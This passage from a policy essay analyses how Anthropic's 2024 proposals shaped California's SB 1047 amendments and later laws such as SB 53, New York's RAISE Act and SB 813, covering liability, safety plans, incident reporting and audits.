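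Mowshowitz replied that reasonable care is a matter of such trade-offs, since it depends on whether a precaution's benefits justified its burden. That is right in principle, but a company still has to guess how a court will weigh the two. Shavell notes that when courts make mistakes about negligence, companies may take excessive care to protect themselves. Ball's concern therefore has some support in economics, even though the bill did not impose strict liability.

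Ball found Anthropic's letter sensible, partly because he thought a company's safety plan would largely determine whether it was liable. This would have given developers more certainty, but Anthropic's amendment was milder than that. Ball also asked readers to imagine a bill like SB 1047 from around 1984 that made computer manufacturers responsible for major harms people committed with their machines. He thought such a law would have left the computing industry worse off. Anthropic had used its laptop comparison to argue that AI was different. Ball admitted that something like the amended bill would be among the lightest ways to deal with models that really were so dangerous, but he didn't think the evidence showed that they were.

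Two trade associations, SIIA and CTA (2024), argued that liability could make models safer only if standards existed for measuring their risks, and that none did. Anthropic agreed that the science was immature but saw this as a reason to prefer liability to fixed rules. The trade groups had a point, because a court also needs some idea of what a careful developer would have done. But a court could at least compare developers' published plans, and it could identify an obviously careless company more easily than an ideal one.

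In a four-page letter, OpenAI argued that Congress should regulate frontier AI because of its implications for competitiveness and national security. A national law would avoid a patchwork of state rules. But OpenAI evidently did not object to all state regulation of AI, since that same month it supported AB 3211, a California bill that would have required labels on AI-generated content. Congress did not act quickly. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that discussions of AI safety had yet to gain meaningful traction at the federal level.

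### Lawsuits against AI companies since 2024

Plaintiffs have begun to test existing liability law. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) reported in June that Florida had sued OpenAI and that the chatbot company Character.AI had settled. Courts had also refused to give chatbots the protection of Section 230, the federal law that shields websites from liability for what their users post.

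Dupré (2026) reported that by September, OpenAI faced more than 50 lawsuits over consumer harm and wrongful death. Thirty were new and concerned OpenAI's alleged role in a school massacre in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. In October, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits, including a negligence claim over the death of a 15-year-old.

No court appears to have held a frontier developer liable for a catastrophe on the scale that SB 1047 addressed. The current cases may establish what care a chatbot company owes its users and the people those users harm, but OpenAI could pay damages in many such cases without coming close to exhausting its assets.

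## How much of Anthropic's proposal was adopted, in 2024 and since

Anthropic got much of what it wanted from the August 2024 amendments to SB 1047, and more from the law California passed a year later. But the veto of SB 1047 blocked what Dempsey called the core of the proposal, a rule tying liability for a catastrophe to the quality of the developer's safety plan, and California has not enacted such a rule since.

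| Anthropic's request, July 2024 | Amended SB 1047 (vetoed) | California law, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers publish their safety plans | Yes, with redactions | Yes, if annual revenue exceeds $500 million |
| No penalty for a weak plan before harm | No fines unless risk is imminent, but court orders possible | No minimum standard for plans |
| Plan quality counts in deciding liability | Yes, as one of four factors | No such rule; ordinary negligence law applies |
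| Abolish the FMD | Yes, but GovOps takes over its main tasks | No agency sets standards for plans |
| Drop cloud customer checks | No | No checks in SB 53 |
| Report incidents within 15 days | No, 72 hours | Yes, but 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk |
| Narrow the whistleblower protections | Hardly | Partly; contractors excluded |
| Drop public price lists | Yes | No price lists in SB 53 |

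### The amendments of August 2024

The biggest change was to fines. The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) kept the July bill's maximum penalties, but it let the Attorney General seek them only if a violation had caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent risk to public safety. The invented developer with its twenty textbook questions could not have been fined until its violation caused such harm or posed such a risk.

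A developer could still have ended up in court before its model caused any harm. The July bill had allowed court orders only after harm or in an emergency, but the final text listed injunctive relief without that condition. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, explained in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that California courts grant injunctions only when a wrongful act threatens irreparable injury. That is a high bar, but a judge might have ordered the developer to test its model properly. KQED reported that the Attorney General had lost the power to sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe, which was right about most fines but not about court orders.

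The amendments also replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care". To judge whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would have considered the quality of its SSP, whether the developer followed it, how it compared with the plans of companies with similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated and managed the risks. Under the final text, these considerations were "relevant but not conclusive", which is close to what Anthropic had requested.

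Another clause required courts to hold affiliated companies jointly liable if they had unreasonably arranged their corporate structure to avoid paying, so a developer could not have escaped a judgment by putting its model in a subsidiary with no money. The clause would not have covered damages larger than the whole group could pay.

The amendments removed the FMD but gave GovOps what Calvin considered the FMD's three most important tasks: updating the threshold for the number of training operations, issuing safety guidance and making rules for auditors. The Board of Frontier Models remained to approve this work and grew from five members to nine. The new seats included one each for experts in AI safety, critical infrastructure cybersecurity, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. This partly answered Anthropic's complaint that the regulator would lack expertise. But GovOps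 could still issue guidance with "more specific components of, or requirements under" the developers' duties, and developers still had to consider it. A company would have been as unsure as in July whether it could safely disagree with that guidance.

The bill became stricter on audits. The final version moved the first annual outside audits up from 2028 to 2026. It also replaced optional guidance for auditors with binding rules, but GovOps had until January 2027 to write them, so the first audits might have come before the rules. Auditors would have checked whether the developer complied with its duties, including the duty of reasonable care. The developer would have had to publish a redacted report but not follow the auditor's recommendations. Even so, an outsider would have judged the developer's plan before any harm occurred, and the public and the Attorney General would have seen the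 findings.

Some of Anthropic's smaller requests succeeded too. Developers would have had to record their tests in detail before releasing a model instead of before training it, and nobody who spent less than $10 million fine-tuning a model would have counted as its developer.

### Three quarters or half

Zvi Mowshowitz compared each request in the July letter with the amended bill. Of the six major requests, he counted three that Anthropic got outright (making plan quality a factor in liability, no Frontier Model Division and no price lists), two that it mostly got (less pre-harm enforcement and narrower whistleblower protections) and one that it didn't get (dropping the cloud customer checks). Of the nine minor requests, he counted five granted, three partly granted and one refused. The refused request concerned the 72-hour reporting deadline, which he said lawmakers kept because it matched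 an existing rule for cybersecurity incidents. He later estimated that Anthropic got at least 75 percent of what it asked for, weighted by importance.

Amodei, who signed the August letter to Newsom, gave a lower figure there. Anthropic (2024) described the new bill as "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill". It was unhappy that GovOps had inherited some of the FMD's powers and that the audit rules were binding. It called injunctions before harm "a vector for overreach" and said lawmakers had not addressed its concerns about whistleblowers at all.

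If the FMD's removal counts as a partial success and the whistleblower request as a failure, Anthropic got two of its six major requests in full, two in part and two not at all.

The final text supports Anthropic's account on whistleblowers. It still protected employees who reported an unreasonable risk of critical harm even if the company had broken no law, and it still counted contractors who worked on those risks as employees. The main concession was that contractors could use the developer's internal reporting process instead of setting up their own. Mowshowitz also gave the bill too much credit on one of the minor requests, an exemption for national security work. The final definition of critical harm contained no such exemption, and the closest provision excused a developer only where its duties strictly conflicted with a federal contract.

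Mowshowitz has the better case on the FMD. The legislature abolished the agency, as Anthropic had asked. GovOps's guidance was not binding, and a company that ignored it would no longer have risked a fine unless its violation caused harm or an imminent danger. Anthropic wrote that the arrangement would probably not lead to unnecessary enforcement before harm occurred, though it found the wording ambiguous.

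Although Amodei thought the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" and that companies like Anthropic could comply, he did not ask Newsom to sign it. The August letter's subject line named the bill without stating a position, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said publicly that the letter was not an endorsement.

Anthropic objected to detailed rules, but Amodei thought a "prescriptive framework" could make more sense once best practices were better established, "perhaps in as little as 2-3 years". The two-year mark passed in August 2026.

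### The dispute over motives

Anthropic helped weaken the bill, and opinions differed on whether this improved it. Among the reactions Mowshowitz collected, David Manheim thought the bill was now unlikely to do much about dangerous models, while Samuel Hammond, who had thought the earlier version went too far, called the new one "a very reasonable bill".

Some critics accused Anthropic of trying to kill SB 1047, arguing that the company's amendments covered so many subjects that every committee in the legislature could have claimed another chance to stop the bill. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, called this "a cynical procedural move straight out of Big Tech's playbook". An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company wanted to refocus the bill on frontier AI safety. The bill still reached the governor.

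Critics have since alleged that Anthropic's leaders first told employees in private that a patchwork of state laws would be terrible, and softened their position only when staff objected. They also allege that Anthropic's resistance discouraged other safety organizations from working for the bill. These claims rely largely on anonymous sources.

Anthropic's defenders say the company pushed for a weaker bill that could become law because the stronger original could not. The votes give this argument limited support. The Senate had passed an earlier version almost unanimously, and Newsom vetoed the weaker bill for reasons that Anthropic's amendments did not address. The amendments may have won votes in the Assembly, but nobody can know whether the July bill would have failed there.

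Michaël Trazzi, who made a documentary about the bill, offers a less dramatic explanation in *Things I learned making the SB 1047 documentary*. He writes that safety-conscious employees wanted Anthropic to support the bill, while Amazon was worried about the cloud customer checks, and that Anthropic took a middle position to please both. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and sells cloud computing, so it had an interest in the checks. Anthropic also objected to them in both letters, but in July it gave a different reason, that federal requirements already covered them. Trazzi names no source for his account of the pressure. His explanation is plausible, but the public record doesn't prove it.

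The August letter is hard to reconcile with the claim that Anthropic wanted the bill to fail. While its largest competitors opposed the bill, Anthropic told Newsom that a leading developer could accept it. Critics can fairly reply that clearly asking him to sign the bill would have helped more.

### SB 53: published plans without the liability rule

In 2025, Wiener followed SB 1047 with SB 53, a narrower bill that drew on the report of Newsom's working group. The Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2025) announced that he had signed it on 29 September, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

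The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) describes the new law as taking "a very light-touch approach". The law's main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, or have started to, and had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. They must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", which is essentially an SSP. The framework has to explain how the company tests for dangerous capabilities, decides whether its safeguards are adequate, protects its model weights and uses outside assessors. The law sets no standard for how well the company must do any of this. A developer can loosen its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

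SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances. As in Anthropic's 2024 proposal, the state can penalize a company for not publishing a plan, not following it or lying about it, but not for having a poor one.

Late in the session, lawmakers cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, which is only 0.2 percent of the revenue threshold for the main duties. They also dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030.

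SB 53 adopted Anthropic's 15-day deadline for reporting incidents. It sensibly makes an exception for incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury, which the developer must report to an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. But SB 53 counts the theft of a model's weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a developer may not have to report a theft until somebody is hurt. SB 1047 would have required a report within 72 hours whether or not anyone was hurt.

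SB 53's whistleblower protections partly follow Anthropic's 2024 proposal. They exclude contractors, as Anthropic wanted, and cover only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. But they protect those employees when they report a "specific and substantial danger" from catastrophic risk, even if the company has followed its framework. Anthropic's 2024 amendments would not have protected such reports.

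SB 53 does not make developers liable for catastrophes or specify how courts should use a safety plan in deciding who should pay. Suppose the invented developer, now with more than $500 million in revenue, published its twenty textbook questions and asked them as promised. The Attorney General could do nothing about the thin plan, just as under Anthropic's proposal. After the attack, victims would have to rely on ordinary negligence law. They could still show a jury how the developer's framework compared with those of its competitors, because SB 53 requires large developers to publish them, but no statute would direct the court to consider the comparison.

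Amodei had warned about this kind of law in August 2024, writing that if the state required only transparency, companies could adopt very weak safety practices while "facing only the very soft incentive of public disapproval". He also wanted "harder incentives", and suggested stronger liability, insurance rules or private regulators. SB 53 does include fines for companies that break their promises, but it doesn't fine companies for making weak promises.

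Anthropic nevertheless endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025. In its announcement, Anthropic (2025) did not mention liability but praised the bill for requiring disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts". SB 1047 did contain some technical requirements, such as the ability to shut a model down. But its central requirement was the SSP, and Amodei had told Newsom a year earlier that its details were up to the companies.

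In its endorsement, Anthropic also called for improvements that would require developers to give more detail about their tests and safeguards and let regulators update the rules as the technology changes. In 2024, Anthropic had worried that a state agency with a similar power would get the rules wrong.

New York followed with the RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025. It also requires large developers to publish safety plans and lets the state fine them for false statements, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. But it gives them only 72 hours to report a safety incident, the deadline Anthropic had opposed in California. Like SB 53, it leaves liability for catastrophes to existing law.

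### SB 813: from immunity to evidence

California came closest to a new liability rule with SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, but the early drafts would have protected developers. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) analyzed a March 2025 version that gave developers immunity from civil lawsuits over harm caused by an AI model if a private organization chosen by the Attorney General had certified the model. A developer with a certificate would have had much less reason to worry about dangers the certifier had missed.

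By May, McNerney had weakened the protection. According to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), certification would have created a "rebuttable presumption" that the developer had exercised reasonable care. Victims could have sued, but they would have had to disprove that presumption. By January 2026, the bill had changed again, and the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) describes a plan for a state commission on AI standards and safety.

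The final version, which Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, no longer included the immunity, the presumption or the commission. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), GovOps has until January 2028 to set up a system for approving "independent verification organizations", expert auditors that assess the risks of AI systems. Developers can pay these auditors at market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result. Newsom signed a bill creating a state registry of AI auditors on the same day, CIO Dive reported.

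No developer has to hire one of the new organizations. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office calls the system a "voluntary flexible framework" in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. SB 1047 would have made annual audits compulsory for the largest models. The new organizations resemble the private regulators Amodei had suggested in 2024, but SB 813 gives a careless company little incentive to use them.

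SB 813 does have one rule for lawsuits. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an auditor assessed the system under one of the law's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. SB 1047 had used almost the same words, but about the quality of a developer's safety plan rather than the existence of an audit. Under SB 813, a developer can cite an audit in its defense, but the law does not say that a court should hold the lack of one against a developer.
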